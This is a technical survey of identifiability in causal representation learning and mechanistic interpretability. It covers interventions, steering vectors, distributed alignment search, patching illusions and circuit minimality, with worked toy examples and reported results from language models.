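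Causes and effects are usually correlated, as France and Paris are, so we can't identify them by looking for independent variables. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) instead ask whether an intervention can change each variable separately. For example, a sink and a mirror often appear together in images, but someone could remove the mirror and leave the sink.

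In the usual model, a mechanism produces each latent variable from its direct causes and random noise, and an unknown mixing function turns the latents into the observation. The researcher has several datasets, called environments, that share the mixing function but differ in one or a few mechanisms. A soft intervention changes a mechanism but may leave the latent dependent on its causes. A perfect intervention removes the latent's dependence on its causes, and a do-intervention also sets the latent to a constant.

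### An example with two latents

Take x = Az, where A has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), and z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian latents with variance 1. The covariance matrix of x has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). For any rotation R, AR fits this matrix as well as A does, as in factor analysis.

In a second environment, the variance of z₁ rises to 3. The covariance matrix now has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), and the change is

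Σ₁ − Σ₀ = 2·(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ.

This matrix has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector, the first column of A, and the rotation is no longer free. We can also find the second column, because Σ₀ is the sum of one rank-one matrix for each latent. Subtracting c(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ from Σ₀ leaves a rank-one matrix only when c = 1. The remainder has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so the second column is (1, 1), up to sign.

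This calculation assumed that the latents are independent. Suppose instead that z₁ causes z₂, with z₂ = z₁ + ε, and that the columns of A are (0, −1) and (1, 1). Then

x = (0, −1)z₁ + (1, 1)(z₁ + ε) = (1, 0)z₁ + (1, 1)ε.

If ε has variance 1, x has the same distribution as before in both environments. The rank-one change now gives the total effect of z₁, including the part that passes through z₂. The direction of the first latent is (1, 0) in one model and (0, −1) in the other, which are perpendicular.

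A perfect intervention on z₂ distinguishes the two models. For example, it could make z₂ independent of z₁ with variance 3 and leave the variance of z₁ at 1.

| Model | Rows of the new covariance matrix | Rows of the change from Σ₀ | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent latents | (4, 3) and (3, 3) | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 1 |
| z₁ causes z₂ | (3, 3) and (3, 4) | (1, 2) and (2, 3) | 2 |

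A change of rank two shows that z₂ has a cause. The third environment then also determines the first column. Subtracting 3·(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ from that environment's covariance matrix leaves rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the first column is (0, −1), up to sign.

A soft intervention that changed only the variance of ε would not have helped, because x would still behave like a mixture of two independent latents, z₁ and ε. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "spurious ICA solution", in which independent noise terms replace the causal variables.

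### How many interventions the theorems require

Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention on each latent is enough for identifiability when both the mechanisms and the mixing are linear. In the worst case it is also necessary, because several models can fit if even one latent is left out. The researcher does not need to know which latent each intervention changed. Soft interventions reveal less, even if they change the strength of the causal influences and not just the noise. They show which latents are upstream of which others, but they cannot distinguish a chain A → B → C from the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C.

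Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, allow the mixing function to be a polynomial. They first show that a learned decoder of the same degree can recover the latents up to an invertible linear map and a shift. If the true decoder has degree two, for example, a learned latent cannot contain z², because its square would then contain z⁴. A do-intervention, which holds one latent fixed, removes the remaining mixing. One encoder output must stay constant throughout the intervened dataset, and it would vary if it contained any other latent. The argument requires the other latents to keep varying in every direction but makes no assumption about their distribution or causal graph.

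Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume only that the mixing function is smooth and invertible. Their proof compares the densities of the data in two environments, as nonlinear ICA does with a second observed variable. If the two environments come from different perfect interventions on the same latent, the ratio of the densities depends on that latent alone. Their general theorem therefore needs two interventions per latent, and the researcher must know which datasets form a pair. With only two latents, one intervention on each is enough, as long as the original and altered mechanisms do not match in a finely tuned way.

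| Result | Mixing function | Data required | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear, with linear mechanisms | Unaltered data and one perfect intervention per latent | Latents up to order and scale, and the graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Unaltered data and one do-intervention per latent | Latents up to order, shift and scale |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two latents | Smooth and invertible | Unaltered data and one perfect intervention per latent | Latents up to order and reshaping, and the graph |
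| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Smooth and invertible | Two different perfect interventions per latent | Latents up to order and reshaping, and the graph |

"Reshaping" here means replacing a latent with an invertible function of itself, such as its cube. This does not mix latents, so it does not affect claims about which latent is which.

Less can be recovered when the evidence is weaker. With imperfect interventions, Ahuja and colleagues recover only blocks of latents, and only if the intervention stops the range of the altered latent from depending on the values of its causes. *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) does not require perfect interventions and recovers an undirected graph that also links any two causes of the same effect. In some cases, it can also recover most of the individual latents. If only the graph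 matters, *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions under which at most one unknown intervention per latent is enough to recover it.

### Interventions on several latents at once

Most of these theorems assume that each intervention changes a single latent. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) allows each intervention to change an unknown group of latents. The method selects a model that fits the data and in which the interventions affect as few latents as possible. If the interventions' effects are strong and varied enough, latent *i* can remain mixed with latent *j* only if every intervention that affects *i* also affects *j*.

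With three latents, for example, three interventions that affect {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are enough to separate them all, although none affects only one latent. In another example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball, and the only recorded action is the torque on the robot's wheels. The robot's position is identifiable, but the other two learned variables may be mixtures of all three positions.

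The theorem assumes that latents can cause one another from one time step to the next, but not within a step. This is a serious restriction for concepts in a text, which have no obvious time steps to separate cause from effect.

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) presented an earlier version of the theory, along with simulations of ten latents. A linear function could predict the true latents from the variables that most of the competing methods learned, but individual variables did not match individual latents. Choosing a sparse graph improved the match, and it usually still helped, though less, when the data violated one of the theorem's assumptions.

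### Changing a concept and changing an activation

To apply these theorems to a language model, we can treat the concepts in a text as the latents and the activation as the observation. An intervention then changes a concept, and the change reaches the activation through the unknown mixing function. Patching instead changes the activation directly, after the mixing, along coordinates the researcher has already chosen.

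In the example with independent latents, the activation is (z₁ + z₂, z₂). A text with z = (1, 0) has activation (1, 0). If a researcher overwrites the second neuron with 1, the activation becomes (1, 1), which is the activation of a text with z = (0, 1). The patch changed one neuron, but it removed the first concept and added the second. If the model's output changes, the researcher cannot tell from this experiment which concept was responsible.

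Testing more patches does not help recover A. The effect of a patch depends only on the patched activation and the later layers, and neither changes if we describe the activation with different concept directions. Two researchers who disagree about A but know the later layers will predict the same output for every patch. To settle their disagreement, they need texts in which a concept changes.

Changing a concept in the text, like probing, does not show whether later layers use the concept. A researcher can test this by using the text changes to find a direction, then patching along it to see whether the output changes.

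Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half of the claims could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. These claims often described patching results with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues also suggest that different uses require different degrees of identifiability. Steering a model may require identifying only the subspace that a group of related concepts shares, but editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual latents.

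### Contrasting prompts as interventions

Researchers can write two versions of a prompt that differ in one concept, even though they cannot change how concepts arise in a model's training data. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a framework in which a concept, such as the language of a text, is a variable that can change while everything else stays fixed. If the model represents the concept linearly, the activation differences should be nearly parallel across all pairs that differ only in this concept.

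*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) proves the closest theoretical result: pairs of observations from before and after random, unknown interventions can identify the latents and their causal graph without labels. Such pairs are hard to collect in most sciences because they must show the same case with and without the intervention. They are easier to obtain for text, since a writer can produce both versions.

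The direction a researcher finds depends on how they construct the contrast. In the model where z₁ causes z₂, let z₁ be how strongly a text concerns France and z₂ how strongly it concerns Paris. The table shows the average change in activation when the chosen concept increases by 1.

| Contrast | Average change in activation |
|---|---|
| Rewrite to increase France, holding Paris fixed | (0, −1) |
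| Increase France and let Paris respond | (1, 0) |
| Rewrite to increase Paris, holding France fixed | (1, 1) |
| Select existing texts with more Paris | (1, 0.5) |

Only the two rewrites that hold the other concept fixed give columns of A. In the last row, the selected texts are also more about France, by 0.5 on average, which shifts the result away from (1, 1).

A method can still identify concepts from selected texts if it uses more than averages. Ahuja and colleagues note that their theorem also covers data selected so that one latent has a fixed value, such as images with the same background colour. For prompts, this would mean selecting texts with exactly the same amount of one concept while all the others vary freely.

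In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) allow the selection to be imprecise. They define the amount of a concept in a text as a·z, where a is a fixed vector, and assume that the selection depends on this amount plus Gaussian noise. The log ratio of the densities of the selected and original data is then a quadratic function of the selected concepts' amounts. With enough datasets, these functions determine each amount up to shift and scale.

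Typically, *n* + 2 datasets are enough to recover *n* concepts, however many other latents there are. Recovering five concepts among 1,000 latents would take seven datasets, whereas under most earlier theorems it would take about 1,000. The selections must vary enough, and for any two concepts there must be a dataset selected for the first and not for the second. In simulations with two to four concepts, the average correlations between the recovered and true amounts were 0.86 to 0.98.

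Rajendran and colleagues did not test this theorem on a language model, but they used the framework to explain why researchers can find a direction for truthfulness by averaging the activation differences between true and false answers to the same questions. If the pairs are diverse, changes in other concepts should cancel out in the average. Adding the average difference to the activations of LLaMA-7B raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 25.7% to 28.8%, compared with 25.8% for a random direction.

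The other changes cancel only if they don't tend to point in one direction. Suppose truthfulness lies along (1, 0) and length along (0, 1), and true answers are longer by 0.3 on average. The average difference is then (1, 0.3), which is about 17 degrees away from truthfulness. Adding more pairs of the same kind only makes the estimate of this wrong direction more precise.

### When several concepts change together

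Pairs that differ in several unknown concepts can still be useful. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder on the differences between activations rather than on the activations themselves, and explains each difference with as few concept changes as possible. Concepts that stay the same within every pair drop out, so the method needs at least as many dimensions as there are changing concepts, not as many as there are concepts in the language.

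The main condition is that, for any two changing concepts, each changes in some pairs where the other does not. The theorem allows every pair to change all the concepts but one, and it allows the concepts to be correlated. It also assumes that the model represents concepts linearly and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

To see what happens when the condition fails, take an example in which topic lies along (1, 0) and sentiment along (0, 1).

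| How the pairs differ | What the differences determine |
|---|---|
| Both concepts change, always in the same proportion | One combined direction |
| Both concepts change, in varying proportions | The plane, but neither direction |
| Topic sometimes changes alone, sentiment never does | The topic direction only |
| Each concept sometimes changes alone | Both directions |

In the third case, the difference (3, 2) could be three units of topic and two of sentiment. It could also be one unit of topic and two units along (1, 1), which is just as sparse. A researcher could therefore report (1, 1) as the sentiment direction, and adding it to an activation would change the topic too.

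Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. The scores below are average correlations between concept labels and the best-matching learned variables. GemmaScope is a published collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders. The linear probe used the labels.

| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only language changes | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
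| Two concepts, which may change together | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |

The advantage was largest for correlated concepts that changed one at a time, as the theory would predict. The data for these concepts were pairs of single words chosen to control what changed. On the refusal data, where nobody knows which other concepts vary between prompts, the new method barely improved on GemmaScope.

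This theorem, like the one for ordinary sparse autoencoders, assumes the right number of learned variables, which here is one for each changing concept. In practice, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used as many variables as the activation has dimensions. When they increased the number of variables beyond the number of changing concepts, the variables matched individual concepts much less closely, but steering became more accurate. A direction that steers a model well may therefore combine several concepts.

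## Steering vectors and aligned subspaces

Researchers often judge a direction by how well it steers a model. They write pairs of prompts that differ in a trait such as formality, average the differences between the activations at one layer, and add the result, called a steering vector, to the activations on new prompts. If the replies become more formal, the researchers may conclude that the vector represents formality. Distributed alignment search tests the more specific hypothesis that a subspace behaves like one variable of a proposed algorithm. Both methods rely on evidence that changing an activation changes the output as predicted, but other directions or subspaces might pass the same test.

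### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect. Steering with a vector v at strength α replaces the activation h with h + αv. If α is small, the logits (the scores the model gives to each possible next token) become approximately

o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x, 0, 0) + αJ(x)v,

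where x is the prompt. The matrix J(x), called the Jacobian, lists how fast each logit changes with each number in the activation. Its null space contains every direction v₀ for which J(x)v₀ = 0. Adding such a direction to v makes no difference, because J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v. For example, if later layers read only the first of two activations, the vectors (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, −5) all steer the model identically.

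Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector at the model's middle layer from 50 pairs of prompts and scored the replies with classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

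In one test they added random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to v. The average size of d between replies steered with and without the addition was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 replies would differ by about 0.11 on average even if the addition had no effect, so these scores show almost no effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the absolute value of d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. They conclude that very different directions can be behaviourally equivalent.

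### How much the tests show

The perpendicular vectors may have been too short to change the replies much. Venkatesh and Kurapath's formula for v does not scale it to length 1. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only 5.7 degrees, so we would expect similar replies from almost any network. If v has length 1, the same addition turns it by 45 degrees, which is a much harder test.

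Another experiment used perpendicular vectors with the same length as v and measured the distance between logits directly. The table shows four of the ten results.

| Model and trait | Effect of adding v | Effect of adding a perpendicular vector to v | Effect of replacing v with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
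| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 |

In Qwen, the perpendicular vectors moved the logits about as far as the steering vectors did, so they were not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that replacing v with a random vector had a larger effect, but a replacement both removes v and adds the random vector. If these two changes move the logits in perpendicular directions, the total shift for formality in Qwen should be √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9, close to the measured 57.8. The pattern can therefore occur even if every direction affects the logits.

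The comparison with principal components has a different weakness. It has no condition without steering, so two vectors could lead to similar trait scores because neither changes the trait. A separate sweep of steering strengths started at zero, but it tested only v and its perturbed versions. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the cosine of −0.54 could equally have been +0.54. For small α, reversing a vector reverses its effect, so both signs could match v only if v and the principal component had little effect on the trait.

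Some other results look less like equivalence. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tested 50 perpendicular directions one at a time, the average size of d exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten model-trait combinations. In a test across different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' variable scores, but d is divided by the standard deviation, so more variable scores would normally make it smaller.

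### Does every prompt have the same null space?

The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so v and v + v₀ are interchangeable on every prompt only if v₀ is in the null space of every J(x). If one prompt has the Jacobian (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), each has a nonzero null space, but the two share only the zero vector. The Jacobian's shape does not guarantee a nonzero null space either, because a language model has many more possible tokens than activations at a layer.

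Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from the activations on 200 prompts instead of from the Jacobian. They counted the directions in which the activations varied by more than a small threshold and found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, depending on the layer. However, 200 activations can vary around their mean in at most 199 directions, regardless of how later layers respond to them. Later layers may also respond strongly to a direction in which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the null space of the Jacobian.

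Evidence from GPT-2 suggests otherwise. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examined the model's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, and found no direction after layer 8 that all later components ignore. A direction's effects could still cancel further on, but exact cancellation on every prompt would be surprising.

### Choosing the shortest vector

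Where there is a null space, a minimum-norm rule can break the tie. For a fixed Jacobian J, exactly one of the vectors with the same effect is the shortest:

v* = J⁺Jv,

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. This is the part of v perpendicular to the null space. To cover several prompts, we can stack their Jacobians into one matrix.

The shortest steering vector that produces a given change depends on the units of the activations. Suppose a trait score equals h₁ + h₂. The shortest vector that raises it by 2 is (1, 1). Now rewrite the network so that the second activation is ten times as large and its outgoing weight is a tenth as large, which leaves the function the same. The shortest vector becomes (1.98, 0.20), or (1.98, 0.02) in the original units. Using the shortest vector to locate the trait would now assign almost all of it to the first activation.

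The rule also discards every direction that doesn't affect the output, even though a model's activations may vary with the trait along those directions. It therefore gives a unique way to control the output but not a unique representation of the trait.

### Different vectors for the same trait

A weaker form of Venkatesh and Kurapath's conclusion holds even without a null space. A trait score is a single number. If it changes linearly with the activation, with gradient g, then all steering vectors v with the same dot product g·v change it equally. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, these vectors form a 4,095-dimensional space. Requiring them to match on more prompts or outputs can rule some of them out, and requiring them to match every logit on every prompt may leave only one. Matching formality scores therefore barely constrain the direction, even if the model's complete behaviour determines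 it.

The wording of the prompts also changes the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors from the same datasets but different prompt formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, and no format was consistently best at steering. One likely reason is that some prompts already contained the answer, so their activations came from the step after the model would have chosen it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that datasets that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy with another, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats.

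A successful steering experiment can show that a vector changes a trait on the tested prompts. To show that the vector is the direction that represents the trait, a researcher needs further evidence, such as data from several environments in which different concepts change.

### Aligning a subspace with a variable

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from an algorithm that a network might implement. In one task, the network receives four objects and should answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An algorithm could test each pair for equality, store the two results as variables, and compare them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace of the network's activations that plays the role of one such variable.

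The test is an interchange intervention, another name for patching. A researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, and replaces the part of the base activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the source activation. If the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base).

To make the same change in the algorithm, the researcher runs it on the base input but sets the variable to the value it takes on the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested input pairs on which the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

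An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the choice of axes matters. A network receives *p* and *q* as 0 or 1 and reports whether both are true. Its hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if the two activations sum to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base value of *p* with its source value should make the output "true", but replacing the first neuron's activation with its source value gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output is "false". If we rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, one axis carries *p* and the other *q*, and patching along them gives the right answer for every pair.

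DAS finds such axes by gradient descent, adjusting a rotation so that the patched network's output matches the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions for each variable, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number.

Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on the equality task and on a language task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another. In the language task, the aligned variable recorded whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split the aligned subspace into one part for each word, because the network had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. Even a perfect IIA therefore did not show what the subspace represents. The algorithm may not be unique either, since Méloux and colleagues found many algorithms that align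 with the same tiny network.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues object that patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose the first of two activations is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it, so its direction is disconnected from the output. Later layers read only the second activation, whose direction is dormant because the activation is 0 on every ordinary input. The table shows what happens when we patch from an input with the concept, (1, 0), into one without it, (−1, 0).

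| Patched part | New activation | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both activations | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two inputs have different values along the diagonal direction because it includes the disconnected activation. Patching along this direction transfers part of the difference to the dormant activation, which later layers read. DAS would select this direction because patching along it changes the output, even though the concept has no effect through this layer on ordinary inputs.

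Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2. In their task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". Earlier research had found that the model passes the position of the repeated name from some attention heads to later ones through the residual stream. The MLP (a block of neurons) in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the repeated name's position, one in this MLP and one in the residual stream after it.

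They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that a patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

| Patched part | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
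| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the output. These weights are the same for every prompt, so the shared null space certainly exists here. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in that null space. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if it had no effect on the three attention heads that mainly copy the name. Removing the disconnected component of the residual-stream direction changed little.

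Directions in the MLP still had an effect when its weights were replaced with random matrices, so a successful patch there is not evidence that the MLP learned to represent the name's position.

### Is the dormant pathway an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They use a toy network from the original paper, where an input *x* produces the activations (*x*, 0, *x*) and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron as the true location of *x* and the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) as illusory. Patching either one from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5.

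Wu and colleagues show that the third neuron can fail the test for illusions. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the original effect. But if we rescale the vector to length 1, as patching along a subspace requires, the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect. So neither version of the test picks out the third neuron as the true location.

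Wu and colleagues also point out that the choice of location depends on the axes. If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, the three new coordinates contribute *x*, −*x* and *x* to the output, and one of the two positive copies of *x* lies along the illusory direction. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of different components, which seem to do different jobs. They also doubt that many layers contain pairs of meaningful directions whose effects cancel almost exactly. Their preferred location therefore depends on the assumption that the boundaries between components matter.

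The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues regard the MLP direction as a failure to find any structure, because it changed only 4.2% of answers. They note that lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components may contribute to the same task, and that three components with this effect could together reverse the answer.

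Researchers disagree less about the location itself. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search (DAS) and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version published under the original title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

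Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how patching a part can have a larger effect than patching the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the two-activation example, patching along (0.71, 0.71) adds 1 to the value that later layers read, and patching along (0.71, −0.71) subtracts 1, so patching the whole activation has no effect.

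DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which rewards larger effects and so favours parts of an activation that have more effect than the whole. In one test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the activation only along a learned direction just before the output changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

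They propose using the effect of the whole activation as a reference. This comparison flags the MLP direction in GPT-2 as spurious, but Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction also exceeds its reference (140.7% versus 123.6%). Exceeding the reference therefore does not prove that a direction is spurious, but it does mean that a larger effect is not evidence of a better location.

### When the alignment map can be any function

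DAS normally searches only rotations of the activations, which assumes that the network stores variables in linear subspaces. Some variables may have a curved representation, however, and the definition of an alignment allows this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function φ, called an alignment map. To patch, they apply φ to the base and source activations, replace the chosen base coordinates with those from the source, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to activation space.

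They prove that with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under four further conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer. Each possible output must result from some activation at every layer. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

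Such a map exists, roughly, because φ can act as a lookup table. Each activation belongs to only one input, so φ can identify the input and assign it any label. One part of the label represents the algorithm's variable, and the rest represents everything else. A patch combines the variable's part of one label with the rest of another. If no ordinary input has the combined label, the inverse of φ can send it to any activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the answer.

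Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice, using invertible neural networks. On the equality task, linear maps matched two proposed algorithms well in the early layers of a small network but much less well in the third. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer for both algorithms. The conclusion that the variables are easiest to find in the early layers therefore depends on using linear maps. IIA for a third algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

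Nonlinear maps also worked on networks with random weights, reaching over 80% IIA on the equality task. On the name task, they aligned almost perfectly with randomly initialized Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. With linear maps, IIA tracked the model's accuracy more closely as it rose.

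The maps generalized to new test examples, but not always to new content. IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on new names can therefore reveal that a map has memorized how to produce the answers. Testing on an untrained network can show how much the map achieves by itself.

These checks do not determine how complex a map should be. A search limited to linear maps can miss variables that the network represents nonlinearly, while an unrestricted search can find almost any variable. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. A localization claim such as "this subspace carries the name's position" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which maps the researcher searched, because the same activations can pass or fail depending on the maps searched. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*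 (2026) studies the related question of which changes of representation preserve an alignment that is already given.

A search restricted to linear maps can still find false alignments. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the proposed variable. In one experiment, more flexible maps that combined a rotation with another linear transformation made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

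## Circuits and groups of neurons

Circuit analysis uses the parts that the architecture supplies, so researchers do not have to choose axes. A circuit is a set of attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons, and some of the connections between them, that reproduces a behaviour when a researcher ablates everything else. Even with the parts fixed, a network can contain several circuits for the same behaviour.

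The earlier network with two pathways is the simplest case. Neurons A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1, so each neuron is sufficient but neither is necessary. The behaviour has no single location, but it does have a unique list of minimal sufficient sets, {A} and {B}. A sufficient set is minimal if it contains no smaller sufficient set.

### Sufficient sets and blocking sets

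The list of minimal sufficient sets can be very long. If a signal passes through ten stages in a row, each with two copies of a neuron, any choice of one copy per stage is a minimal sufficient set, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. A much shorter list, of the minimal blocking sets, contains the same information. A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal destroys the behaviour. The minimal blocking sets here are the ten pairs of copies, and a set is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one member of every pair. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, establish a duality between circuits and blocking sets. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves a similar result for decision trees, where the parts are the input features that settle a prediction.

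Some claims about a part are identifiable even when the circuit is not. If a single neuron, C, passed on the signal after the tenth stage, it would belong to all 1,024 sufficient sets, so C would be necessary whichever circuit a researcher found.

This relation between the two lists holds only if adding parts never breaks a circuit, which is not always true. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, six nodes compute functions of two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. Node v₁ computes x₂, v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ both indicate whether the bits differ, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, and this network shows that they differ.

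| Grade | Requirement | A circuit that meets it but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ (the last grade) |

Many search methods delete parts one at a time as long as the circuit still works. Such a search would delete v₆ and then stop, because removing any other single node changes the output. It would return five nodes, although v₁ alone is enough. Five circuits are subset-minimal (v₁ alone and four pairs), but v₁ is the only smallest one. Choosing the smallest circuit therefore gives a unique answer here, but it cannot distinguish A from B in the earlier example.

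### Backup components and self-repair

A redundant part may do nothing until another part fails. Suppose A copies the input *x*, B computes max(0, *x* − A), and the output is A + B. When *x* is 1, A is 1 and B is 0. If we ablate A, B becomes 1 and the output stays the same. So {B} is a minimal sufficient set even though B contributes nothing when the network runs normally. We can distinguish this network from one with two active copies by recording B's activation on ordinary inputs.

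When part of a language model is removed, other parts can compensate. A 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. It found backup attention heads that are mostly inactive until a researcher ablates the heads that normally copy the name. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reports that when models recall facts, removing one attention layer increases the effect of another.

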